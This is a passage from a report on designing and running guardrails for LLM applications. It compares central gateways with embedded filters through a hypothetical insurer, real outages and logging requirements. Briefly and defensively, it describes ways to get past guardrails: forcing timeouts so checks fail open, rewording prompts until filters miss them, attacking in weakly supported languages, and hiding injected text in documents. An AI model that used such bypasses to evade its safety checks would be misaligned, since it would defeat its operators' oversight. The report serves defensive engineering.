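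Agents add another gap because, according to Microsoft, an agent's own guardrail "fully overrides" the one on its underlying model. If the model's guardrail screens for personal data and the agent's doesn't, the agent runs without that screening, even though the model deployment could still pass its compliance check.

Amazon's version comes closest to enforcing a minimum set of rules that an application can't remove, at least for calls that go through Bedrock. Microsoft's version works more like an inspection system.

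### Identical rules and equal treatment

A filter that applies the same rules to every customer can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Suppose the insurer's chatbot receives 9,000 harmless messages in English and 1,000 in Polish, and the gateway blocks 45 of the English messages and 40 of the Polish ones. The overall false-block rate of 0.85% may look acceptable, but a harmless message in Polish is eight times as likely to be blocked as one in English.

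Measurements of such differences in company guardrails are hard to find. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to let through as many harmless requests as possible while limiting missed attacks. It warns that its overall pass rate "may mask unequal error rates across user groups" but does not study those rates.

A filter that applies the same minimum rules to every customer may still work less well for those who don't write in English. Llama Guard, for example, doesn't support Polish. Model Armor's floor settings, which define its minimum rules, have a separate switch for multi-language detection that an administrator might leave off.

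The insurer could raise the blocking threshold for Polish until the false-block rates matched. But the classifier would then miss more attacks in Polish, and attackers could switch to Polish. A classifier that works better in Polish would avoid that trade-off. A central team is well placed to notice the need for one because it can pool Polish messages from all the applications, and it can then fix the problem everywhere at once.

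Other differences are harder to detect. A gateway can usually identify a message's language, but not whether the customer is dyslexic or writes in a regional dialect. The insurer would have to study a sample of volunteers' messages or look for patterns in complaints.

### The case for local ownership

Application developers usually know best what a rule should allow. Microsoft recommends tailoring guardrails to each agent instead of using a single default, because each agent serves a particular purpose. Developers who own their rules can also release each rule together with the feature it governs. If a chatbot gets a tool for issuing refunds on Monday and a central team adds the matching rule on Thursday, the tool runs without that rule for three days.

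A central team can also become a bottleneck. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from request to decision is

1 ÷ (capacity − requests)

If the security team can review 50 rule changes a month and receives 40 requests, a request takes about two working days on average. With 48 requests, it takes about ten. A 20% increase in requests therefore makes developers wait five times as long. The error they reported continues during that time, and some developers will look for a way around the gateway.

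PayPal keeps part of this work out of the queue. Business units can switch models off for their own staff without approval, and the company can allow automatic approval of some cap changes. The insurer could also let developers tighten any rule, or move a threshold within its locked range, without a review. If that removed 30 of the 48 monthly requests from the queue, the remaining 18 would each take less than a day on average.

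Changes that loosen a rule beyond its locked range still need an outside reviewer, because developers have a reason to underestimate the risk. They hear about every false block from annoyed users, but a leak of medical notes may go unnoticed for months, and its consequences affect the whole company.

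## What happens when the guardrail fails

If every request has to pass a check, the check's outages become the application's outages. Suppose a model provider and the gateway in front of it are each available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. Both are then available

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8%

of the time, so the application's downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5.

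An embedded guard with the same availability as the gateway would affect an application just as much. The designs differ in whether applications lose their guardrails at the same time. The table compares ten applications with independent guards to ten behind one gateway, where each guard and the gateway are available 99.9% of the time.

| Per year | Ten embedded guards | One gateway |
|---|---|---|
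| Application-minutes lost | About 5,260 | About 5,260 |
| Hours with at least one application down | About 87 | About 9 |
| Hours with all ten down | Practically none | About 9 |

The insurer might prefer failures that affect one application at a time. If only the claims chatbot is down, customers can phone a claims handler, who still has the injury-report tool. If the gateway is down, more customers phone while the handlers are without that tool. But assuming the same 99.9% availability for both designs probably favors the embedded guards, because a central team with engineers on call can restore a gateway at night, while a small application team may not notice a broken guard until morning.

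Sasidharan and colleagues report 99.999% availability for PayPal's gateway, or about five minutes of downtime a year. This figure measures past performance on PayPal's own indicator, "availability to business", and is not a commitment. A provider with 99.9% availability is down for about nine hours a year, and a gateway as reliable as PayPal's would add only about five minutes to that.

Operators usually reach such figures by running several copies of the gateway. Two copies that are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently would both be down for about 32 seconds a year. But if a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from something that stops every copy, such as a faulty rule file, the gateway would be down for about 53 minutes a year, and a third copy would save less than half a minute of that.

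### PayPal's rules for failure

A check fails open if traffic continues when the check can't run, and fails closed if traffic stops. PayPal's engineers chose between the two separately for each part of the gateway.

| What fails | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service | Rejects the request |
| A rule on who may use a model | Denies access |
| A spending rule | Denies the request, or only logs the error if the rule is in shadow mode |
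| The data-protection check | Doesn't send the request |
| The model registry or rules, at startup | Refuses to start |
| An update to the rules | Keeps the last version that worked |
| The metrics service | Carries on as normal |

Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a rule on access or data protection is worthless if it silently stops applying during an outage, so those checks fail closed. Metrics only describe the traffic, so losing them shouldn't stop anyone's work.

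If a faulty bundle of rules reaches PayPal's gateway, the running copies continue with the old rules, but a new copy has no old rules and won't start. PayPal could then have trouble adding capacity during a busy period until someone corrected the bundle.

Failing closed also complicates routine maintenance, because stopping the control service for an upgrade would stop the traffic. PayPal starts a full second set of control-service copies, then lets the old ones finish their current requests before shutting them down.

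### Three outages of shared policy services

Google and Cloudflare have both had large outages in which a fault reached every copy of a service at once. The three outages below all began in a shared layer that applies rules to other companies' traffic, though none involved an AI guardrail.

Google's Service Control checks whether each request to a Google Cloud API is authorized and within its quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full account of a Service Control failure. On 29 May 2025, Google added new quota checks. It released the code region by region to catch faults early, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so it never ran during the release.

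That policy change arrived on 12 June, with some fields unintentionally blank. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. In one large region, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, because the restarting copies all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

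Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is the closest of the three to a guardrail failure because it began with a machine-learning classifier. The classifier is part of Cloudflare's Bot Management, which scores every request so that customers can block those that look like bots. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file listing the traits the classifier uses. The software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and Cloudflare distributed it across its whole network.

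Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy at the time. The newer one returned errors, while the older one stayed up but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on the older version with rules to block bots would have turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Those whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

The older proxy's behavior is more worrying for a guardrail because the requests didn't produce errors. The harm also depended on what a score of zero meant. Low scores indicate bots on Cloudflare's scale, but on a violence check where zero means harmless, the same fault would let every threat through, and the gateway's dashboard would show unusually few threats. An alarm on the distribution of scores would catch this fault, which an alarm on the error rate would miss.

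The fault was also hard to diagnose. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes from a database that was only partly updated, so only some of the files were bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Some customers couldn't log in to change their settings because Cloudflare's login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed. The insurer could have a similar problem if its engineers relied on the coding agent to repair the gateway, since the agent's model calls pass through that gateway.

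On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its HTTP traffic. The company was gradually rolling out a change that let its web application firewall inspect more of each request, to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular framework for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds.

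Turning off the tool exposed a bug that had been in the older proxy for years. The code skipped the test rules, then looked for their results and failed when there were none. The outage hit only customers on the older proxy who used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. The newer proxy didn't have the bug, so running two different proxies limited the damage.

A rule that the insurer runs in shadow mode could still affect customers. When Cloudflare turned off its tool for testing rules before release, it brought down live traffic because the test rules and the real ones shared the same code.

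### Outages of AI moderation services

AI moderation services fail too, although their operators publish much less about the causes. OpenAI's Moderation API, which checks text for harmful content, has had at least three incidents since April 2025:

- OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025) records about 48 minutes of elevated errors on 9 April 2025.
- OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) records a partial outage on 1 and 2 November 2025 that lasted about 36 hours.
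- Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026), from a site that tracks outages, dates another incident to 23 April 2026. It lasted a little over an hour.

Some calls may still have worked during the 36-hour outage in November. If all of them had failed, the outage would have used up more than four years of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows.

In the April 2026 incident, OpenAI reduced the errors and delays by adding capacity, and warned that some requests might still time out during the recovery. When a check is short of capacity, whether a request gets checked can depend on how long the application waits.

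A configuration problem can also make a working model unusable. Khazraie Zamanpour (2026) reported on Microsoft's support forum, in *Your request contains invalid content filter policy. Please provide a valid policy*, that calls to every model began failing on the afternoon of 31 March. Replacing the content filter with a new one got around the problem. Microsoft's public reply didn't give a cause.

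The error had status code 400, which Azure OpenAI also returns when its filter blocks a prompt. If the insurer's chatbot treated every 400 as a blocked prompt, it would have told each customer that their question about a flooded kitchen was inappropriate.

A filter's verdicts may also change without any error. *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026), a forum post by a developer at LG Electronics, reported that Azure's filter had started allowing prompts it used to block as highly violent, although the team hadn't changed its settings. One of the prompts only asked for the latest technology news, so the change may have been an improvement. Microsoft's support staff helped the team with its filter settings, but the published summary doesn't establish why the verdicts changed. Any team that relies on an outside classifier can detect such changes by sending it the same test prompts every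 day.

### Whether a safety check should fail open

After the June outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control so that requests continue when a check fails. Cloudflare announced a similar plan in December. If a configuration file was corrupt, Cloudflare's software would use a version known to work or let traffic through without a score.

Failing open is a sensible choice for quotas and bot scores. If a quota check fails open for an hour, some customers exceed their allowance. If bot detection fails open, some websites get unwanted visits. But a guardrail may be there to prevent something irreversible, such as sending medical notes to an outside provider or paying a claim into an attacker's account.

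During an outage, the guardrail can't assess requests, so the insurer has to let them all through or block them all. The insurer can compare these two options using the same costs it used to set its blocking thresholds. The table shows the cost of each option for 10,000 requests, with the cost of one false block as the unit.

| | Claims chatbot | Injury-report tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 5,000 | 5 |
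| Fail closed | 9,900 | 9,999 |

Failing open costs less in both applications, even in the public chatbot, but the chatbot's figure assumes that 1% of requests are harmful. Failing closed becomes cheaper once that share passes about 2%, and attackers who noticed the outage could easily send twice as many requests as usual.

An average for the whole chatbot also understates the risk from its most dangerous tool. Suppose that 1% of requests to change a payout account are fraudulent, and that one fraudulent change does as much harm as refusing 1,000 honest requests. Failing open would then do about ten times as much harm as failing closed. The chatbot should therefore keep answering questions during the outage but stop changing payout accounts.

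Whether the injury-report tool should keep running when a check is down depends on which check it is. Harmful requests are rare there, so the tool can run without the check for them. But nearly every injury report contains personal data, which prompts would expose if the check that masks it failed open. That check should therefore fail closed, as PayPal's does.

Redpanda's gateway rejects a request if it can't complete a guardrail evaluation. LiteLLM's Vigil Guard guardrail also blocks requests by default when it fails, though an administrator can change that. MuleSoft's gateway policy for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails waits up to five seconds by default and then returns an error, unless the administrator has chosen to let unmoderated traffic through.

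Cisco's DefenseClaw fails open by default. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes three separate settings that use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed". One applies when the guardrail returns an invalid reply, and another applies when the agent can't reach the gateway. An administrator who set only the first to fail closed might wrongly believe that the agent would stop whenever the guardrail was unavailable.

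Azure OpenAI's built-in filter has also failed open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, as it stood in 2024, a request still completes if the filter is down or too slow. The reply has the normal success code, and an error in one of its fields states that the filter didn't run. The chatbot would have to check that field before displaying the answer. If its developers didn't know about the field, customers would receive unfiltered answers that looked like any others.

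Failing open on a timeout also lets attackers bypass the guardrail by causing timeouts deliberately. If long prompts slow the guardrail, an attacker can pad a request until the check times out. If the guardrail is shared, an attacker might also flood the public chatbot with requests so that checks for the internal tools time out. The insurer could reduce these risks by limiting prompt length and giving each application its own share of the guardrail's capacity.

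### Filters that miss the same attacks

A guardrail can run perfectly and still be wrong. The insurer might add another filter to catch what the first one misses, but the benefit depends on how often both miss the same attack. If their miss rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share of attacks that both miss is

*pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

For two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, this becomes 1% + 9% × ρ:

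| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many attacks get through as the insurer would expect from independent filters. If the insurer ran the same classifier on the same text at the gateway and in the chatbot, the correlation would be close to 1 and the second check would catch almost no additional attacks.

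Misses can be correlated even between filters from different companies, because some attacks are hard for both. Suppose one attack in ten is in Polish. Each filter misses 74% of the Polish attacks and 3% of the others, and the misses are otherwise independent. Each filter then misses about 10% of all attacks, and both miss about 5.5%. Nearly all of those are in Polish, so adding a filter that works well in Polish would help far more than adding another that doesn't.

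Guardrails that work differently can all fail if they lack the same context. The three that Choi and Kwon tested had little in common technically, but none could detect ransomware from the words "log and wait for review". Adding more guardrails wouldn't have helped unless one of them received the file server's readings.

Checks that use different information are likely to make different mistakes. The insurer's gateway might miss an unusually worded promise to pay, but the wording wouldn't affect a check of the claim's status in the database. Layers built on the same model deserve more suspicion, because text that misleads the model in one check might mislead it in another. All three of MAS-Guard's checks inside the agent, for example, use the same Gemma model.

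The insurer can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same 1,000 labeled attacks. If each filter misses 100 attacks and the misses are independent, about 10 attacks will get past both. If 55 get past both, the correlation between the misses is 0.5. Real attackers may do better than this test suggests, because they can keep rewording a prompt until it passes both filters.

A shared filter also lets attackers reuse their work. If 40 applications rely on one filter at the gateway, wording that gets past it in the public chatbot may also work when an attacker hides it in a document that an internal tool reads. Building the filter into each application doesn't prevent this if all 40 install the same library. Using different filters does, but some of them will probably be worse.

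### Stolen keys and tampered packages

Sasidharan and colleagues call PayPal's gateway a "high-value target" because it handles credentials for every provider. They conclude that it must be as secure as the most sensitive application it serves requires. Applications that handle only public information therefore get more protection than they need, and a gateway first built as a convenience for a few internal tools may need rebuilding before it can handle medical notes.

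PayPal reduces what an intruder could steal. Its gateway fetches secrets from a managed store at runtime, so they don't appear in its code or configuration files, and it removes credentials from request logs. For application traffic, it uses short-lived credentials that work only for the application making the call.

These measures don't protect the traffic itself from someone who controls the gateway. At the insurer, that person could read every prompt and alter the replies. Adding a tool call to a reply for the coding agent might be enough to run a command on an engineer's laptop. An intruder who controlled only the chatbot would get its conversations, its key and its access to the claims database, which is serious but wouldn't affect the other applications.

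Keeping the keys in separate applications gives attackers more places to look. If each of ten applications had an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the insurer would have about a 10% chance of losing at least one key that year. A gateway with the same 1% risk would be breached less often, but the insurer would lose all ten keys in a breach. Central security staff might make the gateway safer than any of the applications, but it is also the target attackers would most want to reach.

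Instead of breaking in, an attacker can tamper with software that the insurer installs. The altered Postmark server, which copied emails to an attacker, worked this way. A tampered gateway package would run where all the keys are held, while a tampered guardrail library would run inside every application that installed it, with that application's access to data. Although the library has no central server, it is still a common point of failure if 36 of the insurer's 40 applications use it.

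The same is true of ordinary bugs. If the inverted condition in OpenAI's homework example had been in the insurer's shared library, every team that installed that version would have blocked its legitimate users. Slow updates leave old rules in place, but they would help here because the first few teams to upgrade would probably notice the bug before the others upgraded.

A deliberate waiting period before installing new versions protects against tampered releases, but exempting the insurer's own guardrail library would speed up tampered releases as well as legitimate ones. The insurer could require a second engineer to approve each release and have applications install only the exact file approved. The gateway's software, including the packages it depends on, needs the same controls.

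### Keeping a failure small

After its two outages, Cloudflare first addressed how quickly changes to settings spread. Its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released software in stages, starting with its own employees, and could reverse a release automatically, but changes to settings went everywhere within seconds. Both outages began with settings that engineers or automated systems had sent out quickly to counter new threats. Cloudflare concluded that such speed is rarely necessary.

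By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which releases a configuration change gradually, monitors its effects and reverses it if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Only if there is no old file does the server fail open or fail closed, and Cloudflare has decided which separately for each case.

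Failing stale (continuing with old rules) suits a safety check much better than failing open, because the check still runs. Yesterday's rules will catch nearly everything that today's would. But they can miss an attack already under way if the security team has only just added the rule to stop it, so the gateway should raise an alarm if any copy of it is still using old rules after, say, an hour.

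A gradual release needs a signal that something is wrong. The insurer could monitor the share of requests blocked as well as the error rate, which would miss a faulty rule that returns valid verdicts that are all "allow". In the earlier example, the chatbot blocked about 1.9% of requests. A rule that blocked everything would stand out almost immediately, but it would take about 160 requests without a block to suspect a rule that blocked nothing. Noticing the same fault could take weeks in the injury-report tool, where one in 10,000 requests is harmful and a well-tuned guardrail rarely blocks anything.

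The insurer could shorten the wait by sending its gateway two test prompts every minute, a known attack and a harmless question, and reversing the latest change if the gateway allowed the attack or blocked the question. The tests would also catch a fault like the bot scores of zero, whether it made the gateway allow too much or block too much.

Redundant copies help more if they don't all change at the same time. Cloudflare is extending a design in which separate copies of a service handle different groups of customers, and updates go to free customers first. The insurer has only a few applications, so it could keep a standby gateway whose rules are always a day old. A faulty rule caught within a day would never reach the standby, so the applications could switch over. The standby should also run its own copies of the classifiers, because shared classifiers could fail for both gateways at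 once.

The insurer also needs a plan for running without a check. If only the gateway's prompt-injection detector is down, the gateway can switch to a simpler check, such as text patterns or a small classifier like the one in *Reflex-Guard*, and restrict what the applications may do until the detector is back. An application whose guardrail is a remote service could also run these simpler checks locally. But if the whole gateway is down and it holds the only keys to the model, an application can't reach the model, even with a local check.

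| What is down | Claims chatbot | Injury-report tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection detector | Answers questions but sends account changes to a person | Continues, with a warning to handlers | Asks an engineer before running commands |
| Model that detects personal data | Uses patterns for fixed formats and refuses uploaded letters | Stops | Continues if a pattern check finds no passwords or customer data |
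| Whole gateway | Shows a claims form and a phone number | Stops | Stops |

Applications can make an outage worse by retrying too often or too soon. If the chatbot, its software library and the gateway each try a failing call three times, one customer's question could produce 27 calls to a provider that is already struggling. PayPal's gateway retries only once, at another endpoint, and only if the connection fails or the service is unavailable. When the insurer's gateway comes back, its applications should wait random, increasing intervals before trying again, so that they don't all send requests at once, as Google's restarting servers did.

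Work meant to make a system more reliable can also cause an outage. Another Cloudflare outage, on 20 February 2026, was caused by a change meant to automate a risky manual step (Cloudflare, 2026). Replacing such steps was one of the goals of the company's resilience program.

Emergency procedures need practice for the same reason. The switch that Cloudflare used on 5 December had worked many times before, but Cloudflare had never used it on that type of rule. Cloudflare has since created backup ways for engineers to reach 18 important internal services during an outage, and held a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026. The insurer could start much smaller, by turning off the injection detector for ten minutes on a quiet morning and checking that the chatbot stops changing payout accounts.

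## What the logs can prove

After an outage, a leak or a complaint, someone has to work out what the guardrails did. At the insurer, an auditor might ask four questions about a single request:

- Did a guardrail check it?
- Which version of the rules did the guardrail apply?
- Why did the guardrail block it or let it through?
- What did the application do next?

With a gateway, an auditor can answer the questions about the check and the rule version the same way for every application, because one program writes all the records. If the guardrails are embedded, the auditor might have to collect the answers from 40 applications that use different field names and delete their logs at different times. A shared logging library would help, but it would reach applications as slowly as a shared guardrail library.

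A gateway's logs can only partly explain a verdict. They can show that a threat detector returned a score of 0.93 against a limit of 0.90, but the application has more of the information needed to judge whether the text contained a threat.

The gateway has even less evidence of what the application did next. PayPal's gateway can report which tools a model requested, but the application may refuse to run them, or they may fail. An agent often includes a tool's result in its next request, so the gateway receives the application's account of what happened. But if a chatbot displays an answer and the customer leaves, the gateway receives nothing more.

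A missing record also proves little. The request may have bypassed the gateway, or the log may have lost the record.

### PayPal's lost records

PayPal's gateway originally sent usage events from its control service through an in-memory queue. Sasidharan and colleagues report that this design lost events without warning when the queue was full, when the service ran out of retries and when a copy of the service shut down. The gateway also lost the record if a client disconnected before the end of an answer, because the token counts arrive last.

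Such losses are most likely during a surge in traffic, when a queue is most likely to fill up. The log may therefore be least complete during an attack or an outage, when an auditor needs it most.

The engineers moved the permanent record to Envoy's access log. Envoy writes an entry for every request, including requests that the client interrupts, that the gateway rejects or that arrive while the control service is down. The control service adds the caller's identity, the model and the cost, using only information it already has in memory. Entries for blocked requests include the same caller details, which helps PayPal investigate abuse. During the change, PayPal ran the old and new systems side by side to compare their records.

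A logging agent on the same machine sends each entry to a log service, and from there it goes to a data warehouse. An entry may arrive more than once, so PayPal's reports count only one row for each request identifier. The gateway generates that identifier and discards any that the client supplies. Otherwise, a client could put the same identifier on 1,000 requests, and the reports would count them as one.

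Envoy writes out its log entries every few seconds, so a crash can still lose the latest few seconds of records. A copy of the gateway that handled 1,000 requests a second and wrote its entries every three seconds could lose about 3,000 records in a crash. If a whole machine fails, PayPal can also lose seconds of entries that the logging agent hasn't sent yet.

Such a loss barely affects a monthly bill, but one of the 3,000 could be the request in dispute. The insurer's chatbot could save the decision record and wait for confirmation that it was saved before doing anything hard to undo, such as changing a payout account. Customers would wait slightly longer, and an outage of the log would stop account changes.

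A log can also contain every record but lack the most useful details. Envoy silently drops information from the control service unless its configuration allows that information through. PayPal's engineers found this problem only when they tested the whole path with a real copy of Envoy. The insurer could check for the same fault by confirming that each test prompt it sends to its gateway produces a complete record.

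PayPal's usage log records the caller, model, number of tokens, price, duration and outcome of each request. It has no field for a rule version or a detector's score. PayPal logs data-protection events separately, for security monitoring and audit. A row in the usage log therefore proves that a request reached the gateway, but not that the gateway scanned it for personal data.

Changes to the rules go into another log, which administrators can add to but not edit, and a change can't take effect without an entry there.

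### A minimal decision record

To answer the auditor's questions, a record has to connect a verdict to a caller, a rule and an outcome. One for the injury-report tool could look like this:

```
request id:     gw-58213      (from the gateway)
trace id:       irt-7740      (from the application)
time:           14 October 2026, 10:14:03 UTC
application:    injury-report-tool
user:           handler-17
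checked:        prompt
rule:           threats, version 41
detector:       violence-classifier 3.2
score, limit:   0.93, 0.90
verdict:        block
action taken:   refused the request
exception:      none for this rule
prompt hash:    9c41...
```

The trace identifier links the record to the application's trace, which lists the steps the application took to complete a task. The prompt hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the prompt's text.

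The log needs separate fields for the verdict and the action because they can differ. In shadow mode, for example, the verdict may be "block" even though the gateway forwards the request. The log should also record the rule version the gateway enforced, since the latest saved version may not have reached the gateway yet. The gateway can record the user reliably only if the application forwards a signed token.

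The gateway should write a record for every check, including those that find nothing. If it logged only blocks, an auditor couldn't tell whether a guardrail had checked a request that leaked medical notes. A check that times out needs its own verdict, such as "not completed", so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

Microsoft publishes a similar format in a software library for monitoring AI agents. It has fields for the decision, the reason, the versions of the guardrail and the policy, and a hash of the input, but only the decision and the type of content are mandatory. A record without either version is therefore still valid. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* describes a further entry for each problem a check finds, with a risk category, a severity and an optional score. Neither format has a dedicated field for exceptions, so a team would have to record them elsewhere, perhaps in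 the reason field.

A common format would make it easier to combine records from different products. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, is an obvious candidate. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, which has the status "Development", defines an event for evaluations of a model's output. The event can include a score, a label, an explanation and the response's identifier. It has no field for the rule version or for whether anything blocked the output.

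In *OTEP*, the GitHub user eeee2345 proposed fields for the rule, the rule set, the severity, the action taken and an identifier for linking records, but that proposal is closed. OpenTelemetry now maintains its generative AI conventions in a separate repository (*Moved*), and they may continue to change. The insurer would probably have to define some fields itself and rename them later.

Embedded guardrails can write directly to the application's trace. The newer engine in NeMo Guardrails does this once developers turn tracing on, according to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*. The trace then contains both the check and the steps around it, so nobody has to match two logs.

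### One disputed block

Suppose a claimant complains that the insurer rejected an injury claim without considering the police statement. The claims handler remembers that the report tool refused to summarize the file. The security team replies that the tool is exempt from the rule on graphic injuries, so the gateway shouldn't have blocked anything.

The table shows what an investigator could learn from each log.

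| Question | Gateway log only | Application log only | Both logs, joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a guardrail check the request? | Yes, at 10:14 | Unclear, because the tool recorded only an error with status 400 | Yes, and its verdict caused the error |
| Under which rules? | Version 41 of the threat rule | Unknown | Version 41 of the threat rule |
| Why did it block the request? | The score was above the limit | Unknown | The police statement quotes a threat |
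| What happened next? | Another request passed at 10:16 | The handler removed the police statement, tried again and saved the summary | The block led the handler to save a summary without the statement |

With only the gateway's log, the investigator can correct the security team, because the threat rule caused the block and the exemption didn't cover it. But the log contains neither the prompt nor a claim number, so the investigator can't tell which document caused the block or whether the request at 10:16 was about the same claim.

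With only the application's log, the investigator can see that the summary omits the police statement, and the handler seems to have chosen to leave it out. Status code 400 could mean a blocked prompt or a badly formed request.

The shared trace identifier connects the failed attempt to the gateway's verdict. The investigator can open the police statement in the claims system and find that a witness heard a neighbor shout, "I'll break your other leg." The detector mistook this quoted evidence for a threat. The insurer can review the claim with the full file and correct the rule. It can also search the joined logs for other cases in which a handler removed a document after a block.

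Without a shared identifier, the investigator would have to match the logs by user and time. That might work for one handler who sends a few requests an hour, but not for a chatbot that sends 50 requests a second under a single credential.

One task can involve several model calls, so the record needs a trace identifier to group the handler's requests and the gateway's request identifier to tell them apart. PayPal's usage record includes both. The application supplies the trace identifier, so a bug could attach the wrong one. In their tests of guardrail coverage, Toyoda and colleagues sent identifiers with each tool call and had the guardrail copy them into its records. They kept the identifiers out of the guardrail's configuration so that they could detect a fabricated one.

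### Rerunning an old decision

The investigator may also want to know whether a recent change caused the block. Suppose the log of rule changes shows that the security team lowered the threat limit from 0.95 to 0.90 that morning. The investigator can apply both versions of the rule to the saved score:

```
version 40:  0.93 is below 0.95  ->  allow
version 41:  0.93 is above 0.90  ->  block
```

The new limit caused the block, and the investigator didn't need the prompt to establish that.

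This works because the rule is deterministic, like PayPal's rules, which Sasidharan and colleagues also describe as replayable. Replaying a spending decision requires the totals from the time of the request, because the caller may have spent more since then. The insurer's check on payout promises should also save the claim's status with each verdict. If the chatbot promised a payment on Monday and a handler approved the claim on Tuesday, rerunning the check on Wednesday against the live database would wrongly clear the chatbot.

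Rerunning the detector is harder because the investigator needs the exact text and the same detector version. An insurer that hosts the detector itself can keep old versions. Toyoda and colleagues identify each software component in their experiments by a digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so that other researchers can run the same versions.

The provider of a hosted classifier may have replaced the model since the original request, which could explain the changed verdicts at LG Electronics. If the insurer resent the police statement to a hosted classifier and got a score of 0.71, the investigator couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the original record was wrong. The score saved at the time is therefore the best evidence of why the gateway blocked the request.

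### Checking the log against other evidence

A decision record is evidence of what a guardrail decided, which may differ from what happened. For example, the chatbot changed a payout account before the parallel check tripped.

Toyoda and colleagues confirm a denial in a guardrail's log only if their kernel sensor finds no sign of the action. If they test without it, they label the results "self-reported and unverified". The insurer doesn't need a kernel sensor for account changes, because it can compare the guardrail's log with the claims database's own history of changes.

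The provider's usage report can give an independent count of model requests. If the provider counted 1,000,000 requests in a month and the gateway recorded sending 998,700, the other 1,300 either bypassed the gateway or had their records lost. Matching totals would be some evidence that the gateway's records are complete, but a duplicate record could still hide a lost one.

### What the law requires

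The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. According to activeMind.legal's reproduction of *Article 19*, providers (the companies that supply these systems) must keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. An insurer that built a high-risk system for its own use could be both a provider and a deployer.

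These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act), and 2 August 2028 for those connected to regulated products (Annex I). A system already in use before its start date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

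Articles 19 and 26 also require financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs as part of the documentation they maintain under financial services law. This would probably apply to an EU insurer with a high-risk system. But the high-risk uses listed for insurance are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so summarizing injury reports may not count as high-risk.

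None of the three articles requires a gateway, and the insurer could meet their requirements with application logs alone. Article 12 covers what the high-risk system itself can record, and Articles 19 and 26 cover logs under the company's control. Gateway logs might help, but they would lack events such as a handler saving a summary.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or people not exercising oversight. This is an interpretation of the law, not part of its text. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* recommends logging users' changes as well as inputs and outputs. At the insurer, only the report tool could record how a handler edited a summary.

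### Keeping prompts out of the central log

The main objection to central logging is privacy. If the insurer's gateway stored every prompt, one database would contain medical notes, staff complaints, legal advice and source code. An intruder or a curious administrator could read material from every department, including those whose own systems tightly restrict access to it.

Agents would make the problem worse because they resend the conversation history with each call. In a 50-call conversation, the user's first message would appear in 50 logged prompts. If the user later asked the insurer to delete that message, the insurer would have to find every copy.

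A gateway can produce useful records without storing prompts. PayPal's usage record has no prompt text, and its metrics service reads copies of the traffic without saving the content. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. Microsoft records the checked content only if developers turn this on.

A log can still be sensitive after the prompts are removed. For example, it may show that an employee used the staff-complaints assistant and triggered a check for self-harm. Free-text explanations can also leak the prompt, because a detector may quote the passage it flagged. A fixed reason code, such as "threats", is safer than a free-text explanation.

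Without the text, however, reviewers can't judge whether a block was a mistake. The insurer could keep only the blocked prompts, but those that a personal-data check catches are among the most sensitive. It would be safer to store these in the application's own system, which already has suitable access controls, and put only a reference in the central log.

The prompt hash lets an investigator confirm that a document is the one the gateway checked. In the disputed case, the investigator could rebuild the prompt from the tool's template and the claim documents, and hash it. A match would confirm that the text was the same, but a mismatch wouldn't show how much the text differed, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. The tool therefore has to log which versions of the template and documents it used, along with details that vary between requests, such as the date.

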